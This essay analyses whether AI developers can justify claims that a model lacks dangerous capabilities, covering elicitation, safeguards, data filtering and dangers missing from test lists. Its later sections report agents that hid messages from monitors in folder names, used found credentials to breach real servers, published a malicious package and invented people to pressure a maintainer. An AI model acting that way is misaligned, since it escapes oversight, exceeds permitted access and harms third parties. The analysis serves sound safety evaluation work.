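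Their main illustration comes from an early generation of models. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The original testers could have run thousands more trials and obtained a very precise estimate of 5% for their own setup, but that would still not have shown what the model could do with Naptime's.

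Better scaffolding may matter less for newer models. Barnett and Thiergart suggested, with little confidence, that models trained to act as agents might need less of it, which would make their abilities easier to elicit. More recent figures from developers do not settle this, because they do not show what happens when someone else finds a better way to use an existing model. Astra's gain of 27 points on the tacit-knowledge test came from a change in how OpenAI counted refusals, and Claude Opus 4's rise from 0.45 to 0.81 came from selecting its best answers.

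When Irregular tested Astra's cybersecurity skills in isolated environments without access to the public internet, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, up to 64 helper agents and many hours to work, and it broke into a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. The targets were different, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of elicitation. But relying on Irregular's tests alone would have put the bound on Astra's capability too low.

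How thorough the tests must be depends on the threat. When the worry is misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers don't have to find everything a model can do, as long as they outdo the people who might misuse it. Developers have an advantage because they can use helpful-only versions and train the model specifically for the dangerous task, while the public has only monitored access. They lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or if they publish them. An inability argument about misuse can therefore depend on how well a company protects the weights. Such an argument is also easier to make about amateurs than about governments, whose abilities are partly secret.

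When the worry is that a model will act on its own, testers have to find something close to its true limit rather than just outdo an attacker, because the model might use abilities that no human tester discovered. Training the model on the dangerous task works best where people can supply examples of success. It can bring out skill with known kinds of software flaw, but nobody has examples of undiscovered kinds. A proxy is also less reliable here, since the model might reach the same end without the tested ability, by a method no human would use. Sandbagging would make the limit even harder to find.

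Barnett and Thiergart are right that repeated failures don't prove a model incapable. But a capability bound only has to be justified, not proven, and their own account of misuse explains how it could be. If skilled testers with special access work hard for weeks and can't get a model to do something dangerous, an amateur with a subscription is less likely to succeed. The dispute over misuse is therefore mostly about whether testers can get more out of a model than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing tests were extremely likely to miss important threats or to bring out too little of a model's ability. Their objection is much harder to answer when the danger is a model acting autonomously.

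Another kind of evidence depends less on perfect elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing a new model with an older one that a developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model does consistently worse on relevant tests under the same conditions, it probably adds little danger, even if nobody has found the full capabilities of either model. This comparison can usually clear a model that is well behind the leading models, but not the most capable model in the world, because it has no stronger predecessor.

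### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

Developers can also respond by taking precautions while they are uncertain. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that, under the company's 2025 policy, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. So when testers couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the policy still required the stronger protections.

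Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the main trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic, the group without Claude averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, a 2.53-fold uplift.

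This was below the level of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for acceptable risk, but the company decided the result was too close to that level to rule out the danger. That was sensible because the trial was imprecise, with a margin of 13 percentage points either way on each average. If we take those margins at face value, people without Claude might average only 12%, which would make a score of 63% an uplift of more than 5, the level Anthropic considered a significant additional risk. They might also average 38%, which would make the uplift only 1.7.

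Other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. The model scored 0.83 on one of the virology tasks when Anthropic took the best of five attempts. However, it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the warning level of 27, and everyone in the planning trial made critical errors. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the model was too close to the threshold for the company to rule out the risk, though the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky.

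The same tests did clear a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, so the rule did not treat every result as a reason for alarm. But once a model has crossed one threshold, or might have, the developer needs a bound at the next, and that bound becomes harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic's next threshold in this area now concerns new weapons made by well-resourced teams. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, observed that Anthropic's case depended on tests that required a lot of human work, and that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May.

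OpenAI's decision about Astra's cyberattack capabilities followed a similar pattern but came faster. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI cited expert judgment and internal evaluations from the previous few days that indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, but it gave no scores. Outsiders could not check this conclusion the way they could check Anthropic's, though a company needs less evidence to justify taking precautions than to justify doing without them.

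*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) presented the evidence on September 1, by which time the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

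The expert assessments were more decisive. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It broke the operating system within 12 hours. After that, no further statistics about failed attempts could have restored the bound. OpenAI still had to extrapolate a little, because one of its two conditions for Critical requires success against "many" hardened critical systems.

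### From inability to safeguards

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also put Claude Opus 4 on sale when it announced its decision. When a bound fails, the developer can still release the model by arguing that safeguards will prevent the serious harm it might be able to cause.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers. One measure limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying something as large as a model would be slow and attract attention.

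These safeguards need testing too, and the evidence for them is much like the evidence for inability. Testers try to get around the safeguards, and the developer gains confidence when the testers fail. Anthropic had already learned of a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and said it had found ways to fix them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on refusals alone, and adds monitoring, account restrictions and investigations of misuse.

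The safeguards also have to deal with the model's own behaviour. This already concerned OpenAI because other models it had built had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards. When it found that Astra might have Critical abilities, it kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

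OpenAI had not shown that Astra was incapable of causing this harm, so it needed evidence about whether Astra would tend to. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. The previous model tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the 3/n calculation still limits how low a rate the tests can establish. OpenAI also cautioned, in a later update to the system card, that the absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

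A developer that cannot show its model lacks a dangerous capability can fall back on safeguards only while it controls the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer that cannot bound what others will get out of its model has good reason to restrict access to it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model or correct a mistake in its tests. Anyone can remove the refusals, retrain the model and build better scaffolding. The developer therefore has to determine before publishing the weights whether the model lacks the capability, allowing for elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet.

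## What a complete inventory of a model's knowledge would and would not show

A complete inventory of what a model knows would remove much of this uncertainty. Nobody has one, but if it existed and listed every fact and skill in the model without errors, a developer could look up whether the model had a piece of knowledge instead of wondering whether its testers had tried hard enough. The inventory would not by itself answer the objection that a list of dangerous capabilities may leave some out, because the developer would still have to work out which of the model's knowledge was dangerous.

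### Recognising a dangerous entry

An inventory of a large model would probably have many millions of entries, nearly all of them harmless. To find the ones that matter, a reviewer must ask who could use each entry to cause serious harm, and how. Answering that question requires a threat model, just as choosing tests for dangerous capabilities does. For example, a reviewer who has never considered engineered pandemics will take an entry on how flu viruses adapt to mammals for ordinary biology. If a developer doesn't test for a danger because nobody thought of it, reviewers will probably overlook the same danger when they label the inventory.

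Labelling is hard even when people know what they are looking for. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had to separate threat-related biology from the rest to remove it from a model's training data. They started with 24,453 papers on threat-related subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which other researchers had already labelled. A language model then extracted technical terms from the threat-related papers to make a blocklist of 6,178 terms, including "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics", which are also common in ordinary medical research. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were false alarms.

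O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of exam questions to define what they wanted to remove, and did not try to decide for themselves which knowledge is acceptable. Nobody can write such questions about a hazard that no one has thought of.

Another AI model could label entries much faster than people can, and it might notice some dangers that people would miss. But its developers would have to tell it what counts as dangerous or trust it to come up with its own threat models. The labels would also go out of date. For example, how an old industrial controller handles errors matters little until a water company installs that controller in its pumping stations.

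### Facts that are dangerous together

Facts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Knowing only which night a museum's guard has off, when the alarm is due for servicing, or which window has a broken catch may not matter much, but a burglar who knows all three can plan a break-in. A reviewer who reads the inventory one entry at a time would see no reason to flag any of them.

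Checking combinations of facts is much more work than checking the facts individually. An inventory of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 1,000 facts, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A reviewer who spent one minute on each combination and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about four years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 years for the triples. A million facts would make about 500 billion pairs.

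These figures exaggerate the problem, because most combinations are meaningless. A reviewer could skip nearly all of them by looking only for sets of facts that would help with a known kind of attack, but this again requires a threat model. A model also cannot build on every fact it can state. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model generalise when it learns something new, from "inert" facts, which it can recall but cannot use in this way. A plain list of facts would not show which ones were active.

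Models can also infer facts that no document in their training data states. In *Connecting the Dots*, an early demonstration, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on about 25,000 examples of the distances and directions between known cities and five mystery places. Each place was identified only by a label, such as "City 50337", and was at least 2,000 kilometres from every known city. The model could work out where a place was only by combining examples. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also often pick out a typical food of the place, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

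The model probably made the inference during training, because it essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead. Treutlein and colleagues were concerned that a developer might remove every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave hints scattered through, say, descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. But they found this kind of inference unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to use it for anything dangerous, though GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5.

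Later experiments found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models that had learned to choose risky options could report that they were risk-takers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about later examples.

A true inventory would include whatever the model had already inferred, so these results don't count against it directly. They do show that a catalogue of the training texts can't substitute for such an inventory.

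Connections between facts also make it harder to act on an inventory. If a developer finds a dangerous fact in the inventory and deletes it from the model, the model may be able to reconstruct it from the facts that remain, according to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026). For example, if the model still knows that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, it can work out again that Anna is Clara's grandmother. To study this problem, the researchers mapped what models knew about characters in novels, and had to record both the facts and which facts supported which others.

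Models have a limited ability to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that knows who A's father is and who taught him, and must name that teacher. Models can learn to do this without writing out the steps, but only with a great deal of training data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a similar skill by asking for a year that a model could find only by first identifying another person. The skill barely appeared even in models with 8 billion weights that had trained on a trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and most of the models did little better than guessing.

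This is only modestly reassuring. Leading models are far larger, and according to the paper, larger models may well do better. A model that writes out its steps can identify the person first and then look for the year. A user misusing a model can also do some of the combining.

### Abilities gained after the inventory

An inventory describes a model at one moment, but prompts, tools or further training can extend what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. Models trained without threat-related biology did well once the abstract was in the prompt. An inventory would have correctly recorded that these models lacked the knowledge, but it would have been a poor guide to what they could do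 with a search engine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about models that can retrieve material online.

O'Brien and colleagues add the qualification that a model that only passes on what it finds in a search probably gives the user little extra help, because the user could have searched too. This is a fair point when the worry is a person looking for facts, but a weaker one when the model can also carry out the work or is acting on its own.

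With more computing time, a model can also derive new knowledge from what it already knows. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's explicit knowledge from its implicit knowledge. Its example is the task of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A model may be able to check a colouring but not produce one directly, though in principle it could find one by checking enough candidates. An inventory that listed only the ability to check would be accurate but would not show what the model could find through a long search.

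Further training can make an inventory obsolete. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more "post-training", the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from general text. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% after the extra training and before any attempt to limit its hacking skills. A perfect inventory of K3 would have given little idea of this improvement. Tests have the same weakness. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in an evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, but that score was not an upper bound on what further training could produce.

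A company can make a new inventory after each round of its own training, but once it publishes the weights, it can't inventory the versions that other people train.

### What an inventory would add

Despite these limits, an inventory would be very useful for finding unlisted hazards. A tester finds only what some question or task brings out, whereas a reviewer reading the inventory could come across an entry nobody had thought to ask about. Recognizing a danger in a written entry is often easier than thinking of it unprompted. If a model trained on genomic data had learned an unknown way for viruses to evade immunity, biologists reading the entry might see the danger at once and write a threat model for it, even though the inventory would not label it as a hazard.

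A complete inventory would also be better evidence than tests that a model lacks some piece of knowledge, because it would not depend on getting the model to produce what it knows. In one experiment in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a small model had learned facts as plain statements. When the researchers asked for those facts in list form, the model produced only 4% of the ones it could complete correctly as statements. Changing the prompt raised this to 99.5%. Testers who used only the list form would have concluded that the model knew almost none of the facts, but an inventory would have included them.

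Evidence that a model lacks a fact could support a bound on its dangerous capabilities only if the harm depends on that fact and the model cannot work it out, look it up or get it from a user. An unpublished detail of a weapon's design might meet these conditions, but a step that anyone can find in a textbook would not.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can get some of this evidence without an inventory by controlling a model's training data. If they remove all the material on a subject before training, they have a reason to think the model doesn't know the subject, and that reason doesn't depend on how well they test. Preventing a model from acquiring a capability also looks easier than removing it later, which is extremely hard according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

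O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from their blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version filtered the main phase in the same way, but in the final phase a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Even when they used this second program throughout training, filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

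The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions about subjects related to biological threats. They dropped many of the original questions because models could guess the answers. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%. They used two question formats. One gave the model four possible answers together. The other, called "cloze", measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, which made it harder to guess by comparing answers. Chance is about 25% in both formats.

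| Training data | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, cloze | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter in final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores on the cloze questions to about chance, with little or no loss in general ability. Their multiple-choice scores stayed above chance, perhaps because the options still gave clues to the answers.

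The ignorance was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related papers, and the models still resisted. People can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it was not very large. They think an attacker would mainly struggle to obtain good training material. None of the defences they tried withstood further training combined with relevant text in the prompt.

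Moonshot's results with Kimi K3.1 Pro were much less encouraging. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during post-training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then gave the model the source code of programs with recently disclosed flaws, along with a short hint, and three attempts to make each program run code of an attacker's choosing.

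The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aimed to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. By that standard, a small reduction can matter. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the cuts took Kimi from above its rival to below it. But a score of 81% cannot support an argument that the model is unable to hack.

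Two differences between the experiments probably explain much of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Moonshot started with K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. The tests also differed. The biology questions mostly tested recall of specific facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Moonshot's model was given the source code and could use its general programming skill to find a way in. Removing that skill too would have made the model worse at the work Moonshot's customers want from it.

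In both cases, someone had to know what to remove. A broad filter may still remove some unlisted hazards by accident. The strict biology filter discarded about one document in twelve, including a good deal of harmless science, and might also have removed a biological danger that nobody had described. It would not have removed an unlisted danger in finance or engineering, and applying equally broad filters to every subject would leave a model that knew very little.

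## How dangers come to be missing from the list

Data filters and tests both target dangers that someone has named, so neither can show that a developer's list is complete. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), which helped to establish testing for dangerous capabilities, already warned that it might be hard to anticipate every path to extreme harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argued that dangerous capabilities could arise unpredictably and go unnoticed.

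Barnett and Thiergart ask whose ideas the testers have to anticipate. If the worry is misuse, testers must think of every path to harm that a malicious person would think of. That is demanding, but they can hire virologists and professional hackers, who know the attackers' methods and, being human, think in similar ways. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer might be able to justify a claim to have covered these paths. When the concern is a system acting on its own, testers must think of every path the system might find, including those no human would notice, and nobody knows how to show that they have done so.

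Gaps in a list also matter more when something is searching for them. A farmer who mends nine of the ten holes in a fence may lose as many goats as before, because goats walk along it until they find a gap. An attacker will look for the unguarded route, and so may a model trying hard to finish a task.

The contrast between misuse and autonomous harm is likely to shrink as models improve, because an attacker can ask the model for ideas. Barnett and Thiergart say testers could claim to have covered misuse of future models only if those models had no unexpected capabilities that malicious people could learn about and use. They also expect coverage to become harder if models learn new skills on their own after testing, or if AI systems do so much of the research that people no longer understand it well enough to know what to test. They think a developer needs either a comprehensive map of future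 paths to harm or a robust argument that a new model could not exploit an unanticipated one.

This is a strong argument that lists will have gaps, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the gaps are. To judge that, we have to look at what developers have missed.

### Four ways to miss a danger

A danger can be missing from a developer's tests for several reasons:

- Nobody has thought of it.
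- People know about it, but the developer doesn't test for it.
- The developer considered it and left it off the list.
- The developer lists the domain, but no test covers the path that leads to the harm.

More imagination would help mainly with dangers nobody has thought of. In the other situations, someone already had the relevant idea, and the developer could have acted on it.

The same danger can be missing for different reasons at different companies, and outsiders can't always tell why. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except for anything that would alert malicious people to a new kind of attack. A danger missing from a developer's public list may therefore be on a private one.

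### Known but untested

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later said it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks included no specific test for it. The results of those checks looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

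OpenAI needed to know how often this model would flatter, which is a question about propensity. A capability bound would not have helped, since every capable language model can flatter.

The criteria for choosing dangers also tend to exclude this kind of harm, because it builds up over many conversations. Suppose 500 million people use a model and its flattery contributes to one death per million users. Those 500 deaths would be ten times the number in California's SB 53 definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition would not apply because they would not come from a single incident. Anthropic mentions sycophancy and the encouragement of users' delusions in its February 2026 risk report, but only as subjects it studies outside its four priority categories.

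### Considered and left out

OpenAI had tested its models for persuasion before it chose, in April 2025, to remove the category from the scope of its Preparedness Framework. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework was meant "to focus on catastrophic risks" and did not cover all of OpenAI's safety work.

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework lists manipulation again and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework sets out three levels of danger for each of its other categories but none for manipulation, so there is still no stated level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI would have to act.

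Anthropic left cyberattack out of its four categories. The February report covered part of the danger, because its sabotage category includes a model that plants or exploits security flaws inside an organisation that relies on it. It did not cover criminals or governments using a model to attack other people.

That omission looked strange in the months that followed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company's researchers tried it on. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release publicly, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that this led the White House to reconsider its hands-off approach to AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies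 warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI.

People were also misusing models already on sale. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) described cases between December 2025 and August 2026 involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic thought the main danger was broader than the discovery of new flaws, because AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack.

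In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi called the omission of cyberattack from the August report "odd, even now". He understood the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice the company had to deal with them. That seems right, although the omission has probably done less damage than it could have, because Anthropic tested for hacking ability anyway.

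### A listed domain with an untested path

The tests caused some of the clearest surprises of 2026. To measure how well a model can hack, testers give it a difficult target, remove some of its safeguards and let it work for hours. The testers had thought carefully about what criminals might do with a capable model after release, but much less about what the model might do during the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one way a danger can be missed. OpenAI ran its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, in "sandboxes", separate virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. But the agents could reach an internal service for installing software packages. In May, one agent left a note there asking the others for a missing file. Others began to reply, and agents came to use the service as a message board for sharing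 ways to get online.

In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security team closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. Within days, the agents made another by hiding messages in folder names. One agent then found login credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and shared them with the rest. The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

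The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. When the intended way to solve a task was too hard, or perhaps did not exist, the agents looked for another. Many of them already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how they had found it, though OpenAI's version did not.

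OpenAI tracks hacking ability, and its governance framework covers loss of control, so both relevant domains were on its lists. But the levels in that framework describe what "the model" can do, while these agents pooled the work of many separate runs. OpenAI thinks this gave them abilities well beyond those of any one agent. Even a careful bound on what one agent can do would not have limited what the group could do.

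An internal team at OpenAI also noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The path to harm was not on the list, even though someone at the company had seen an agent take it.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository most people use to install Python software, and fifteen real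 systems installed it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was not real.

At first, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It had changed its mind by September, when it published a fuller assessment and reported a fourth incident. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both faults before and did not regard them as a new kind of misalignment.

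Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. Once it thought to build such a test, the behaviour was easy to find. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models were in about 30%.

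Something similar happened in July when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent thus used manipulation, the danger OpenAI had found so hard to fit into a framework, during a hacking test.

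AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A tester can therefore dismiss a danger for good reasons that no longer hold a few model generations later.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 are harder to classify. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies withheld their methods and said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public.

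People had foreseen that a model might find weaknesses like these, even if nobody had known about these particular ones. In July, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK was not in use, so the result endangered nobody, but Anthropic advised researchers to consider what to do if a model broke a system that people were using.

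The July work also showed how easily testers could have missed the ability if they had accepted the first answer they got. Anthropic asked the same model to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. At first, the model made no serious attempt, on the grounds that improvement was impossible. It found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one only after a researcher told it several times to keep looking for something new.

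Neither company's published thresholds clearly cover this path. OpenAI's levels for cyber offence describe finding flaws in systems and running attacks, but do not mention breaking the mathematics those systems rely on. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Yet both companies tested for the ability before releasing the models, which gave them time to warn the US government and restrict access to the findings. This success came more from testing beyond the thresholds than from the thresholds themselves.

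### A danger that experts overlooked

None of these cases is a clear example of a danger that nobody had thought of. A case from biology comes closer, although AI had no part in it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost only one form of each. Some biologists hoped to build a bacterium from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such "mirror bacteria" might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies.

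Scientists had known since the nineteenth century that molecules can be left- or right-handed, and they knew that immune systems recognise pathogens partly by molecular shape. A few people had worried about mirror organisms earlier, but most experts were thinking about how such organisms could be useful. A complete inventory of what those experts knew would have included the relevant facts, but no warning that mirror organisms could be dangerous.

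The scientists recognised the danger when they thought nobody would be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least another decade. A danger from AI might not leave that much time.

Mirror bacteria also show how a danger can belong to a listed category but be missing from the tests for it. A new and highly dangerous organism falls under new biological threats, a category that OpenAI and Anthropic both list. But the four tests OpenAI used to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could help experts create such threats dealt with viruses and proteins, and none involved building a cell.

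### Counting the cases

The table sets out the five cases that involve AI.

| Danger | Why it was missing | Had a developer listed the domain? | Had developers tested for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Known but untested | No | No |
| Persuasion | OpenAI dropped it | Yes | OpenAI had until 2025 |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic left it out | Yes | Yes |
| Agents attacking real systems during tests | No test covered the path | Yes | No |
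| Cryptographic weaknesses | Published thresholds did not clearly cover the path | Yes | Yes |

Four of the five fell in a domain that at least one developer had already listed, which favours the short list. If the most serious surprises usually turn up in familiar domains, a developer can do a lot of good by testing those domains more thoroughly and by borrowing from other companies' lists, as Anthropic could have done by taking cyberattack from OpenAI's.

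The count is less impressive than it looks, however. A developer can deliberately leave out only a danger that somebody has already thought of, so persuasion and cyberattack were predictably on another list. The other three cases could more easily have gone either way, and two of them fell in a listed domain. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often lists fail, especially since we know about them only because someone noticed them.

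Broad labels also make it too easy to claim that a list covered a danger. OpenAI defines loss of control as risks from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The category includes anything a model does by itself that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Almost any harmful thing that a model does against its developer's wishes would fit. On a loose reading, even GPT-4o's flattery might count as a distortion of human behaviour, and so as manipulation.

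It is fairer to ask whether developers had a test that could reveal the danger before it did harm. They did for cyberattack and cryptography, and in both cases Anthropic found the danger through tests that its list of priority categories did not call for. They had no such test for sycophancy or for agents that attack real systems. Persuasion is hard to judge, because OpenAI stopped testing for it and no major incident has shown whether that was a mistake.

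The objection therefore still holds, but not in the form its supporters often stress. They tend to worry about dangers that no human could have imagined, and the record contains no clear example of one. In most of the failures, somebody knew about the danger but nobody wrote the test, the warning did not reach the right people, or an old judgment had gone out of date. Developers can do something about failures like these without an inventory. But the record is a poor guide to dangers beyond human imagination, because nobody can record such a danger until it has become visible, and by then it is easy to find a label for it.

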